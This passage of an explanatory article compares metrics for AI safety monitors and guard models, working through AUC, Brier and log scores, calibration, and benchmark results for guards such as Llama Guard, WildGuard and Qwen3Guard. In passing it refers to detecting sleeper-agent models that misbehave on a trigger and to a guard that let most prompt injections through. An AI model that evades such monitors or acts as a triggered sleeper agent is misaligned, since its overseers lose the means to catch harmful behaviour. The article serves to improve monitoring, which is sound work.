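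We would expect this pattern from the formula in any case. AUC and the discrimination term both stay the same under any strictly increasing change of the scores, but the Brier score also includes miscalibration, which can vary freely between forecasts with the same ranking. If all the forecasts had been well calibrated, their Brier scores would have differed only in discrimination, and AUC would have tracked the Brier score about as closely as it tracked discrimination. How often AUC and the Brier score disagree about a group of monitors therefore depends a good deal on how much the monitors differ in calibration.

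Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest using the discrimination term in place of AUC. Discrimination is in the same units as miscalibration, so a developer can subtract one from the other. Monitor A's miscalibration of 0.224 exceeds its discrimination of 0.035, so the base rate is a better forecast than the monitor's scores until someone corrects their scale. Subtracting its calibration error of 0.472 from its AUC of 0.90 would not show this, because those two measures are in different units.

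## Can the order still reverse when both monitors are calibrated?

The order can still reverse if the monitors' ROC curves cross. Monitor A overtook Monitor B after recalibration because A's ROC curve lies above B's along its whole length. When two curves cross, each monitor is better over part of the range, and AUC and the Brier score weight those parts differently. Recalibration can't remove this disagreement because both monitors are already calibrated. The better choice then depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

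### Monitors C and D

Suppose two more monitors score 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. Monitor C reliably detects only one type of misbehaviour, which accounts for half of the harmful transcripts, and it gives those 50 a score of 1. It can't distinguish the other 50 harmful transcripts from the 900 harmless ones, so it gives all 950 the same score, 50/950, or about 0.053.

Monitor D relies on a weaker sign, found in most harmful transcripts but also in many harmless ones. Its high group contains 90 harmful and 270 harmless transcripts, so it catches 90% of harmful transcripts at a false-positive rate of 30%. Each monitor's score for a group equals the share of harmful transcripts in that group, so both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

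| | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 1 (50 harmful, 0 harmless) | 0.25 (90 harmful, 270 harmless) |
| Low score | 0.053 (50 harmful, 900 harmless) | 0.016 (10 harmful, 630 harmless) |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Log score | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| Caught at 1% false positives | 50.5% | 3% |

D has the better AUC, but C has the better Brier and log scores. There are 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript, and AUC counts each tied pair as half. C orders 45,000 pairs correctly and ties the other 45,000, so its AUC is 67,500/90,000 = 0.75. D orders 56,700 correctly and ties 30,600, so its AUC is 72,000/90,000 = 0.80. The Brier score is the mean squared error, which is p(1 − p) for a calibrated group in which a share p of the transcripts is harmful. C's squared errors total 47.4, all from its low group, and D's total 67.5 + 9.8 = 77.3.

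The last row of the table assumes that straight lines connect the points of each ROC curve. A point on such a line represents flagging a random part of a group with tied scores. To keep D's false-positive rate at 1%, the operator would flag a random thirtieth of its high group. On average, that thirtieth contains nine harmless transcripts and three harmful ones. C catches 50 harmful transcripts before it raises a false alarm. The two curves cross at a false-positive rate of 20%, where both monitors catch 60% of the harmful transcripts.

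An operator who trusts the scores sets the threshold from the cost of a miss, as in the example of Monitors A and B.

| A miss costs as much as | Threshold | C's total cost | D's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 false alarms | 0.167 | 250 | 320 |
| 10 false alarms | 0.091 | 500 | 370 |
| 49 false alarms | 0.02 | 900 | 760 |
| 100 false alarms | 0.0099 | 900 | 900 |

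If a miss counts the same as a false alarm, C's user flags 50 transcripts and misses 50 dangerous ones, while D's user flags nothing and misses all 100. If a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms, C's user flags everything and has 900 false alarms. D's user has 270 false alarms and ten misses, equivalent to 270 + 10 × 49 = 760 false alarms. C does better when a miss counts as less than 6.75 false alarms, and D does better between 6.75 and 63. Above 63, both users flag everything. Many people would count missing dangerous behaviour as much worse than 6.75 false alarms, and for them D is the better monitor here despite its worse Brier score.

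### Scores as weighted averages of losses

The Brier score favours C because of the cost ratios it averages over. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a representation that the statistician Mark Schervish studied in 1989, in which every proper score is a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds:

mean score = ∫ L(t) w(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here L(t) is the height of the Murphy curve at threshold t. It equals 2t times the share of transcripts that are false alarms plus 2(1 − t) times the share that are misses. The weight w(t) can't be negative, and the score is strictly proper if w(t) is positive at almost every threshold. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing w.

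The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, with w(t) = 1. Half of the weight goes to thresholds above 1/2, which suit users who consider a false alarm worse than a miss. Only 5% goes to thresholds below 0.05, which suit users who consider a miss more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

For the log score, w(t) = 1/(2t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that this weights cost ratios equally on a logarithmic scale. Ratios between 10 and 100 therefore get as much weight as ratios between 1 and 10, whereas the Brier score gives the higher range about a fifth of the weight it gives the lower one.

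C's Murphy curve is lower than D's at every threshold above 0.129, which is 87% of the range, giving C a Brier score advantage of 0.033 there. D's curve is lower between 0.016 and 0.129, but this reduces C's advantage by only 0.003. D's Brier score is 63% higher than C's overall, while its log score, which gives more weight to low thresholds, is 30% higher.

A proper score with most of its weight between 0.016 and 0.129 would rank D higher. Two proper scores can therefore disagree about calibrated monitors, just as AUC and the Brier score do, so a developer can't choose between them just by checking that they are proper. Flores and colleagues have derived versions of both scores that cover only a plausible range of cost ratios.

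### When a reversal is impossible

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as many times as their Murphy curves. The curves for C and D cross once on each plot. If one calibrated monitor's ROC curve is never below the other's, then its Murphy curve is never above the other's, and it does at least as well on every proper score. Its AUC is also at least as high, so AUC and a proper score cannot rank the two monitors in opposite orders.

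The proof uses the fact that a calibrated monitor's scores already contain the information about how many transcripts are harmful. Let F(x) be the share of transcripts with a score of at most x, and let b be the base rate. For a calibrated monitor,

L(t) = 2t(1 − b) − 2 ∫ F(x) dx, for x from 0 to t

so the gap between two Murphy curves at t is twice the area between the monitors' F curves up to t. The gap between the ROC curves, measured at points where both monitors flag the same share of transcripts, depends on the area between the same two F curves, added up along the other axis. The two gaps therefore change sign equally often.

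This result holds only if both monitors are calibrated. In the solar-flare comparison, MCSTAT discriminated better than ASSA, but their Murphy curves crossed because MCSTAT was poorly calibrated. A developer can recalibrate two monitors with isotonic regression and then check whether their ROC curves cross. If the test contains few harmful cases, though, a small crossing may be noise.

An equivalent form of the theorem uses sharpness. One calibrated forecast is sharper than another if its values are more spread out towards 0 and 1, and the sharper one is better on both plots. Neither C nor D is sharper than the other, because C gives a few transcripts a score very far from the rest, while D separates two large groups by a moderate distance.

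AUC and the Brier score measure this spread differently. Take two transcripts at random and look at the gap between their scores. For a calibrated monitor,

AUC = 1/2 + (average gap) / (4b(1 − b))

Brier score = b(1 − b) − (average squared gap) / 2

With C, the two scores in a pair differ in 9.5% of pairs, by 0.947. With D, they differ in 46% of pairs, by 0.234. Across all pairs, D's average gap is larger (0.108 compared with 0.090), so D has the better AUC. C's average squared gap is larger (0.085 compared with 0.025) because squaring gives much more weight to its rare large gaps.

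### Hand's objection to AUC

AUC can also be written as an average loss, but the weights then come from the monitor itself. In the notation used here, the formula that Flores and colleagues give for calibrated scores is

AUC = 1 − (average of L(s)) / (4b(1 − b))

where s is the monitor's score on a randomly drawn transcript. In other words, each of the monitor's scores serves as a threshold, weighted by how often the monitor gives it out. For C, the threshold is 0.053 in 95% of the draws and 1 in the other 5%. For D, it is 0.016 in 64% and 0.25 in 36%.

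The statistician David Hand objected to this in 2009. Choosing a threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and that judgement should come from the application. If AUC is an average over cost ratios, it uses different ratios for different classifiers, so comparing two AUCs is like measuring two people with different rulers. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that Hand called this dependence on the classifier "absurd".

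C and D show how much this can matter. The table gives the average loss of each monitor at C's thresholds and at D's.

| | C's average loss | D's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| At C's thresholds | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| At D's thresholds | 0.045 | 0.072 |

AUC ranks D above C because it compares C's loss at C's thresholds (0.090) with D's loss at D's thresholds (0.072). D would also have the lower loss if both monitors used C's thresholds, but C would have the lower loss if both used D's.

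Hand proposed the H-measure instead, which makes comparisons consistent by using the same distribution of misclassification costs for every classifier. His original version concentrates the weight around equal costs and gives little to extreme ratios, so it doesn't suit an operator who considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

AUC is still popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. AUC was the most common metric at the health conference and the second most common, after accuracy, at the other two. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used the log score.

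### The reply

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, defend AUC by changing the way the operator chooses the threshold. They argue that a scoring model has no expected loss until someone decides how to turn its scores into decisions. If the operator treats scores as probabilities and sets the threshold from the costs, the expected loss over evenly spread cost ratios is the Brier score. But she might distrust the numbers and use only their order. She could then let the costs determine what *share* of cases to flag. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she flags half of them, and if a miss is nine times as bad, she flags 90%. Averaged over the same cost ratios, her expected loss is

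b(1 − b)(1 − 2 × AUC) + 1/3

This loss falls steadily as AUC rises, and the rule for choosing the threshold is the same for every model, so Hand's objection no longer applies.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two models tested on the same data. A naive Bayes model (a simple probabilistic classifier) had an AUC of 0.79, and a decision tree had 0.67. The naive Bayes model had the higher expected loss when the scores determined the thresholds (0.328 compared with 0.231), but the lower expected loss when the costs determined the share of cases flagged (0.188 compared with 0.248).

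For C and D, the share-based rule gives expected losses of 0.288 and 0.279, so D is slightly better, as AUC implies. But both losses are far higher than the 0.047 and 0.077 that the same monitors achieve when the operator sets thresholds by score. Even a monitor with perfect ranking would have a loss of 0.243 under the share-based rule, because an operator with equal costs would flag 500 transcripts when only 100 are harmful. The reply makes AUC coherent, but as a measure of a policy that wastes calibrated scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend the Brier score when a model's scores are reliable, and AUC when they are unreliable and there isn't enough good data to choose thresholds from the ROC curve.

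The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls AUC incoherent provided that the decision about each object depends only on its own score and the threshold, not on the scores of other objects. Flagging a fixed share breaks that condition, because whether a transcript is flagged depends on how many others score higher. Some oversight works this way, as when a team that can read 50 transcripts a day reads the 50 with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. Flores and colleagues accordingly assign AUC to cases where a quota of uncertain size limits the number of positive decisions, and the Brier score to cases where each decision is independent.

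Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, relates both metrics to averages of the Youden index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate at a given threshold. If the share of cases flagged is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average Youden index is AUC minus 1/2. If the probability threshold is instead equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average for a calibrated monitor is its Brier skill score, the fraction by which its Brier score is lower than that of always predicting the base rate.

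This explains the order of C and D. C catches more harm when the operator flags less than 24% of transcripts, and D catches more when the operator flags a larger share. D is therefore ahead on the Youden index for 76% of possible shares. C is ahead at every threshold above 0.25, where D flags nothing, and those thresholds make up 75% of the possible range.

A quota of known size does not justify using AUC. If the team can review 50 of 1,000 transcripts, it would catch 50 harmful ones using C and about 12 using D. Baranovski gives a similar example, in which a lender can make three loans and five of the ten applicants would repay. Of the three applicants ranked highest by the model with an AUC of 0.80, two would repay and one would default. All three ranked highest by the model with an AUC of 0.72 would repay. The first model has the higher AUC because it ranks better near the bottom of the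 list, where the lender makes no loans. Baranovski recommends comparing models by the Youden index of the policy the decision maker will follow.

### Is AUC a proper score?

AUC isn't strictly proper, because halving every predicted probability doesn't change it. But if the outcomes are independent, ranking cases by their true probabilities gives the highest expected AUC. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* finds that AUC need not be proper in general, so a wrong order can sometimes have a higher expected AUC than the true one.

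This can happen with just four transcripts. Suppose the first two come from the same agent run. There is a 55% chance that both of them are harmful and the other two are harmless, and a 45% chance that only the third is harmful. The true probabilities of harm are then 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0. Ranking the transcripts in that order gives an AUC of 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, or 0.70 on average. Moving the third transcript to the top gives AUCs of 1/2 and 1, or 0.725 on average.

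The wrong order does better because AUC is the share of pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless transcript, that a monitor ranks correctly. Four transcripts form four pairs if two are harmful but only three if one is, so each pair counts for more in the second case. With two or three transcripts, the number of pairs is the same whenever both kinds are present, so the problem can't arise. In a test set of thousands, the effect should be small unless harmful transcripts come in large clusters. A developer who tests a monitor on many transcripts from a few runs therefore has more reason to be careful.

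A comparison from outside AI safety suggests that relying on a ranking metric can also hide real differences. In *The Loss or the Architecture?*, Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026) studied models that predict which of several events, such as death from cancer or from another cause, will happen first and when. They trained neural networks with three loss functions on 20 tabular datasets and three sets of pathology images, then evaluated the results with two proper scores, two ranking metrics and two calibration measures.

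The proper scores showed clear differences between the loss functions and between the networks. The concordance index didn't, even for models tuned with a loss designed to improve it. Alberge and colleagues conclude that a study reporting only this index would have found that none of these choices matter. The index failed to separate the models but didn't put them in the opposite order, so this isn't a reversal like that of C and D. Not all the models were calibrated, so calibration may account for part of the differences in the proper scores.

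### True-positive rates at low false-positive rates

Much of the ROC curve is irrelevant to an operator who can accept very few false alarms. *PSA*, a post on an AI alignment forum, asks researchers who present classifiers for misalignment to report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes. These plots give false-positive rates from 0.1% to 1% as much width as those from 10% to 100%.

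The argument comes from research on privacy attacks, in which an attacker uses a classifier to extract sensitive information about people. One attack might identify the sensitive fact with certainty for one person in 1,000 and do no better than chance on everyone else. Another might do very slightly better than chance on everyone. The two can have the same AUC, barely above 0.5, but only the first is a serious threat, because it exposes some people's secrets with certainty. The work that the post draws on therefore reports true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 0.001% and 0.1%.

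C and D differ in the same way, though less extremely.

| False-positive rate | C catches | D catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 15% |
| 30% | 65% | 90% |

The post was a response to Anthropic's work on detecting sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. The classifiers in that work all had AUCs of 97% to 99%, so AUC was little help in choosing the best one. Anthropic's graphs enlarged the part of the curve with false-positive rates up to 5%. Readers could use them to estimate the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, but not at 0.1%, so they couldn't tell whether a new classifier was better than the old ones at 0.1%. A reply to the post supplied the logarithmic plot and the missing rates.

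Low false-positive rates matter most when harm is rare. At a base rate of 10%, D becomes the better choice once a miss is 6.75 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one transcript in 10,000 is harmful and both ROC curves stay the same, a miss has to be about 7,500 times as bad, because D then adds thousands of false alarms for each extra harmful transcript it catches. This is a strong reason to prefer C for ordinary misbehaviour. But missing a catastrophe may be more than 7,500 times as bad as a false alarm, and in that case someone who looked only at false-positive rates up to 5% would choose the wrong monitor.

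These rates also depend on very few test cases. A set with 900 harmless transcripts can't measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because that would be less than one false alarm. With 10,000 harmless transcripts, about ten false alarms determine the threshold, and the true rate at that threshold could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%.

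## Do tests of guard models and refusals show reversed orders?

Published tests contain reversals, but most involve a single model or model family. The most consistent reversal is between two confidence scores from the same model. Few tests of guard models report both AUC and a calibration metric, so much of the evidence relies on other ranking metrics, some of which also depend on the model's error rate.

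### Safety-Flag and its ranking metric

*Safety-Flag*, the content moderation benchmark, is the most detailed of these tests. It puts seven public safety datasets into one format, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The items include jailbreaks, harmless prompts that look dangerous, moral judgements and statements about social groups. The benchmark tests whether six general-purpose language models and four guard models flag each item. The general-purpose models are small and several generations old, so the results are more useful for comparing metrics than for choosing a moderation model today.

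The benchmark measures a model's confidence as the probability it gives to the verdict it chose, rather than the probability it gives to the prompt being harmful. A model that gives one prompt a 2% chance of being harmful and another a 98% chance is therefore 98% confident in both verdicts. ECE here compares this confidence with the model's accuracy.

The benchmark measures ranking with the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. An operator might let the model decide the items it is most confident about and send the rest to human reviewers. Coverage is the share of items the model decides, and risk is its error rate on them. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

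For example, a model might give four verdicts, one of them wrong. If it is least confident about the wrong one, the error rates among its one, two, three and four most confident verdicts are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and their average, the AURC, is 0.063. If it is most confident about the wrong one, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.521. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the expected AURC is the overall error rate, 0.25.

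AURC therefore mixes the quality of the ranking with the number of errors. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) agree that a metric should reflect both, but object that AURC gives too much weight to very confident errors. AURC can even get worse when either the ranking or the number of errors improves and the other stays the same. They propose dividing the errors by all items instead of only those the model classifies. In the example, the area then runs from 0.063 to 0.25, so the most confident error adds four times as much to the area as the least confident one, instead of eight times. This change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

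A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a good AURC. A guard that scores every harmful item 0.4 and every harmless item 0.1 has a perfect AUC of 1, but it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5. If half the items are harmful, half its verdicts are wrong and its AURC is about 0.15.

### Five models in different orders

*Safety-Flag* ranks five of the six general models. It leaves out Qwen2.5-32B because that model ran only once and partly at reduced numerical precision.

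| Model | ECE | Log score | AURC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.730 | 0.246 | 54.1% | 9.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 1.506 | 0.082 | 7.5% | 27.2% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 2.441 | 0.096 | 26.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 1.263 | 0.137 | 10.2% | 40.3% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 1.422 | 0.300 | 7.7% | 84.8% | 46.4% |

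OLMo has the best ECE and log score, but it misses more than half of the harmful items and comes fourth on AURC. Gemma has the best AURC and the lowest miss rate. The 95% intervals for the two models are far apart on AURC but overlap slightly on ECE, so Gemma's lead over OLMo on AURC is more certain than OLMo's lead on ECE.

The paper doesn't report correlations between these metrics, but they can be calculated from its table. With the models ranked from best to worst on each metric, Spearman's coefficient is +0.4 between ECE and AURC, and −0.6 between the log score and AURC. With only five models, neither coefficient can be distinguished from chance. If the rankings were unrelated, coefficients at least this far from zero would occur 52% and 35% of the time, respectively. The table is evidence that reversals happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

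Every reversal between ECE and AURC involves OLMo, since the other four models are in the same order on both. OLMo's lead on ECE also depends on how the errors are averaged. The table's ECE pools all the items before sorting them into bins, so overconfidence on one dataset can cancel underconfidence on another. When *Safety-Flag* calculates ECE for each dataset and averages the results, OLMo's rises to 0.172 and it loses the lead, while Gemma's hardly changes, at 0.171. The correlation between ECE and AURC then rises from 0.4 to 0.7. OLMo's ECE is 0.446 on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and answers where it misses 94% of the harmful items, but only 0.039 on another dataset. The paper prefers the pooled figure because ECE is biased upwards in small samples, but the errors would not cancel for an operator whose traffic resembles only one of the datasets.

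The log score reverses the order of more pairs, seven of the ten possible, because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. Qwen2.5-7B is wrong less often than OLMo, but its log score is more than three times as high, and therefore worse, because it is more certain when it is wrong. The penalty for a correct verdict is at most 0.693, which corresponds to a probability of one half. The average penalty for Qwen's errors must therefore be at least 9.2, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The average penalty for OLMo's errors is at most 2.3, which corresponds to about 1 in 10.

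Half the items are harmful, so giving every item a probability of 0.5 would beat all five models on both ECE and the log score.

AURC needs a similar check, because here it puts the models in the same order as their overall error rates. One way to separate how well a model ranks its errors from how many it makes is to rescale AURC so that 0 is the best possible ordering of the model's own errors and 1 is the expected result of a random ordering. The rescaled scores, calculated from the table, are 0.40 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.42 for Gemma, 0.46 for Mistral, 0.51 for Llama and 0.71 for OLMo. OLMo falls from fourth to last, and the correlations become −0.1 for the pooled ECE and −0.9 for the log score. Traub and colleagues warn that rescaling keeps AURC's excessive weight on confident errors, but OLMo is far enough behind that its last place is fairly convincing.

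### What AUC might have shown

The paper and its appendix don't report AUC, but the benchmark's public files include each model's verdict and confidence for every item, which is enough to calculate it. The published error rates give only one point on each ROC curve. If the curves are concave, OLMo's AUC is between about 0.68 and 0.89, and Gemma's is between about 0.83 and 0.96. Gemma's AUC is probably higher, but the ranges overlap.

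OLMo's high miss rate seems to come partly from its threshold. The models answer by choosing option A or B, and *Safety-Flag* also tested them with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped. On a set of adversarial prompts, the swap raised OLMo's false-alarm rate from 5% to 31% and lowered its miss rate from 33% to 9%. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate only fell from 0.62 to 0.60, as we would expect if the swap moved OLMo along the same ROC curve. For Gemma, this difference was 0.63 before the swap and 0.64 after, so the two models were about equally good at separating items that should be flagged from those that shouldn't.

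OLMo judged moral actions poorly with either order of the letters. It missed 80% of the immoral actions with the original order and gave false alarms on 73% of the acceptable ones after the swap. The difference between the two rates was 0.17 with the original order and 0.25 after the swap, compared with 0.68 and 0.50 for Gemma. A lower threshold would therefore fix much of OLMo's problem on adversarial prompts but little of it on moral judgements.

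### Two confidence scores from one model

The most consistent reversal in *Safety-Flag* comes from measuring confidence in two ways, as the probability of the chosen option and as the model's own rating from 1 to 10. Both measures apply to the same verdicts, so the error rate can't explain any difference in AURC between them.

| Model | ECE, option probability | ECE, stated confidence | AURC, option probability | AURC, stated confidence |
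|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

For all six models, the stated confidence is better calibrated but worse at showing which verdicts are wrong. Some of the differences in AURC are small. Qwen2.5-7B's two values, for example, are 0.102 and 0.096, and the first is well inside the 95% interval for the second. The stated confidence probably separates right from wrong verdicts less well partly because its ten-step scale creates many ties.

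An operator who wants to send doubtful verdicts to reviewers should use the option probabilities here, despite their worse ECE. The scale of these probabilities is also easier to correct than their order, since fitting one number per model on labelled data cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict or how the verdicts ranked by confidence.

### Calibration error on harmful and harmless items

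An overall ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident about harmful items or harmless ones, so *Safety-Flag* also calculates ECE for each class.

| Model | ECE on harmful items | ECE on harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.030 | 0.730 |

OLMo has the best ECE overall but the worst on harmful items, and the reverse is true of Llama. Llama confidently flags nearly everything, so it is usually right about harmful items and usually wrong about harmless ones.

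These figures are closer to error rates than to measures of calibration. On harmless items, they rank the five models in the same order as false-alarm rates do. Even a perfectly calibrated guard would show calibration error when harmful and harmless prompts are measured separately. Suppose it gives a group of prompts a score of 0.3, and 30% of them are harmful. It flags none of them, with 70% confidence, so it is wrong on every harmful one. Splitting the error by class shows which kind of mistake a model makes, but a developer shouldn't try to bring both numbers to zero by recalibration.

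### General models and dedicated guards

The comparison with dedicated guards excludes the moral judgements, which the guards were not designed for. On the other six datasets, the guards raise fewer false alarms and have lower calibration errors than the average general model.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
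| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |

Aegis and WildGuard are the only pair of guards whose order is reversed, with Aegis better on ECE and WildGuard better on AURC. The correlation between the two metrics, again calculated from the table, is 0.8, but this is weak evidence of agreement because there are only four guards. Aegis and WildGuard were each trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets, which may help explain why they lead. Without those overlapping tests, the guards' average ECE is 0.13, still lower than that of the general models.

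ShieldGemma has a better (lower) ECE than the average general model, but it misses almost three times as large a share of harmful items and has a worse AURC. Its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it misses are outside its scope.

### Which moderator costs least?

*Safety-Flag* also compares the general models by cost, counting each miss as some number of false alarms. If a share π of the items is harmful and a miss costs λ false alarms, the expected cost per item is

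(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

The paper calculates this for five base rates, from 1% to 50%, and counts a miss 1, 5 or 10 times as heavily as a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B does best in nine of the 15 combinations, OLMo in five and Gemma in one. OLMo does best at all three weights when 1% of items are harmful, and at 5% and 10% when misses and false alarms count equally. Gemma does best only when half the items are harmful and a miss counts ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

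The comparison leaves out flagging nothing, which has a lower weighted error than OLMo in all five combinations where OLMo wins. The table below gives the weighted errors for 1,000 items when ten are harmful and a miss counts as much as ten false alarms.

| | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 97 | 5.4 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 184 | 0.9 | 193 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 |
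| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48 | 3.5 | 82 |

At this base rate, OLMo has a lower weighted error than Qwen2.5-32B as long as a miss counts as fewer than about 19 false alarms, but it beats flagging nothing only if a miss counts as more than about 21. No weight on misses makes OLMo the best choice, and the same is true at every other base rate. Its wins therefore don't justify choosing a moderator by ECE. They mostly reflect how much false alarms add to the total when nearly everything is harmless. Llama Guard 3 does better than flagging nothing in this example, though its error rates come from six datasets instead of seven.

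These costs apply only if each model keeps its default threshold. An operator who could adjust the thresholds would need the full ROC curves to compare the models.

### Thirteen guards on six datasets

A larger comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 guards from seven families and found moderate agreement between ranking and calibration. Its ranking metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the true-positive rate. Unlike AUC, AUPRC changes with the base rate.

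Lek and colleagues built one of the guards, LLaDA-Guard, themselves. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming that the text is unsafe and once assuming that it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, rather than a predicted label. It converts this score to a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless texts are equally common.

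| Guard | AUPRC (rank) | ECE (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 (1) | 0.122 (8) |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 (3) | 0.088 (2) |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 (5) | 0.077 (1) |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.906 (6) | 0.089 (3) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 (9) | 0.098 (5) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 (10) | 0.137 (10) |

Each ECE value here is the average of a guard's published results on the six datasets that also have an AUPRC. Across all 13 guards, the correlation between the two rankings is +0.56, and 22 of the 78 pairs are reversed. As with OLMo, a few unusual models account for most of the disagreement. The three Qwen3Guard models rank first, second and fourth on AUPRC but seventh to ninth on ECE, and 18 of the 22 reversed pairs include at least one of them.

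Qwen3Guard 8B and LLaDA-Guard are in opposite orders on AUPRC and calibration error on four of the six datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard has the better AUPRC (0.898 against 0.845) but three times the calibration error (0.120 against 0.040). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is also worse at the default threshold of 0.5 (0.689 against 0.776). Qwen3Guard's better ranking would help an operator who can set a suitable threshold, but one who keeps the default would do better with LLaDA-Guard.

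The direction of the miscalibration can also change with the material. In Messoudi and Mansar's test, a Qwen3Guard model scored prompt injections far too low and let most of them through. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard 8B flagged about 20% of harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. They used its strict mode, which probably contributed to the false alarms.

The published averages of ECE, Brier score and log score include this harmless set, which has no AUPRC because it contains no harmful items. Including it lowers the correlation between AUPRC and ECE to +0.32. AUPRC's correlation is higher with the Brier score (+0.53) and the log score (+0.46), as one would expect if proper scores also improve with better ranking. LLaDA-Guard has the best average on all three calibration metrics, but its own developers ran the comparison, so it is weaker evidence for that guard than an independent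 comparison would be.

The two proper scores also rank some guards in opposite orders. Llama Guard 4 has a much better Brier score than Granite Guardian 2B (0.127 against 0.207) but a much worse log score (1.687 against 0.626). Llama Guard 4 must be giving very low probabilities to some outcomes that then occur, as the ASSA forecast of solar flares does.

### Comparisons that report less

Many comparisons can't show a reversal because they report only one family of metrics, or neither. *Safety-Flag* lists an audit of nine guards' calibration by Liu and colleagues, and a separate study of when to pass moderation decisions to people. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples and ranked them by recall. It lists AUC among its metrics, but its main results table gives only recall, precision, F1 and accuracy, all at a fixed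 threshold.

A fixed threshold can greatly affect a model's rank. Qwen Guard comes first in this comparison with a recall of 84%, but it also flags about 46% of the safe samples. The comparison counts its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting that label as safe would reduce recall to 47% and move the model to tenth place. AUC would be less sensitive to this choice if the evaluator used a continuous score.

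*CorrectGuard* (2026) reports both ranking and calibration metrics but finds no reversed order. It tests models that estimate the chance that a security guardrail's verdict is correct, using datasets the models weren't trained on. The models had a high AUC for every guardrail, but none was well calibrated; the lowest ECE was 0.206.

### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Refusal Index, a ranking metric that measures whether a model declines the factual questions it would get wrong. The index is the Spearman correlation between a model's chance of refusing each question and its chance of answering it wrongly. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means refusals have no monotonic relationship with errors.

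One answer isn't enough to determine either probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index by running the model twice. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, but it must answer those questions in the second. Each question then belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the model refused it and whether its answer was wrong.

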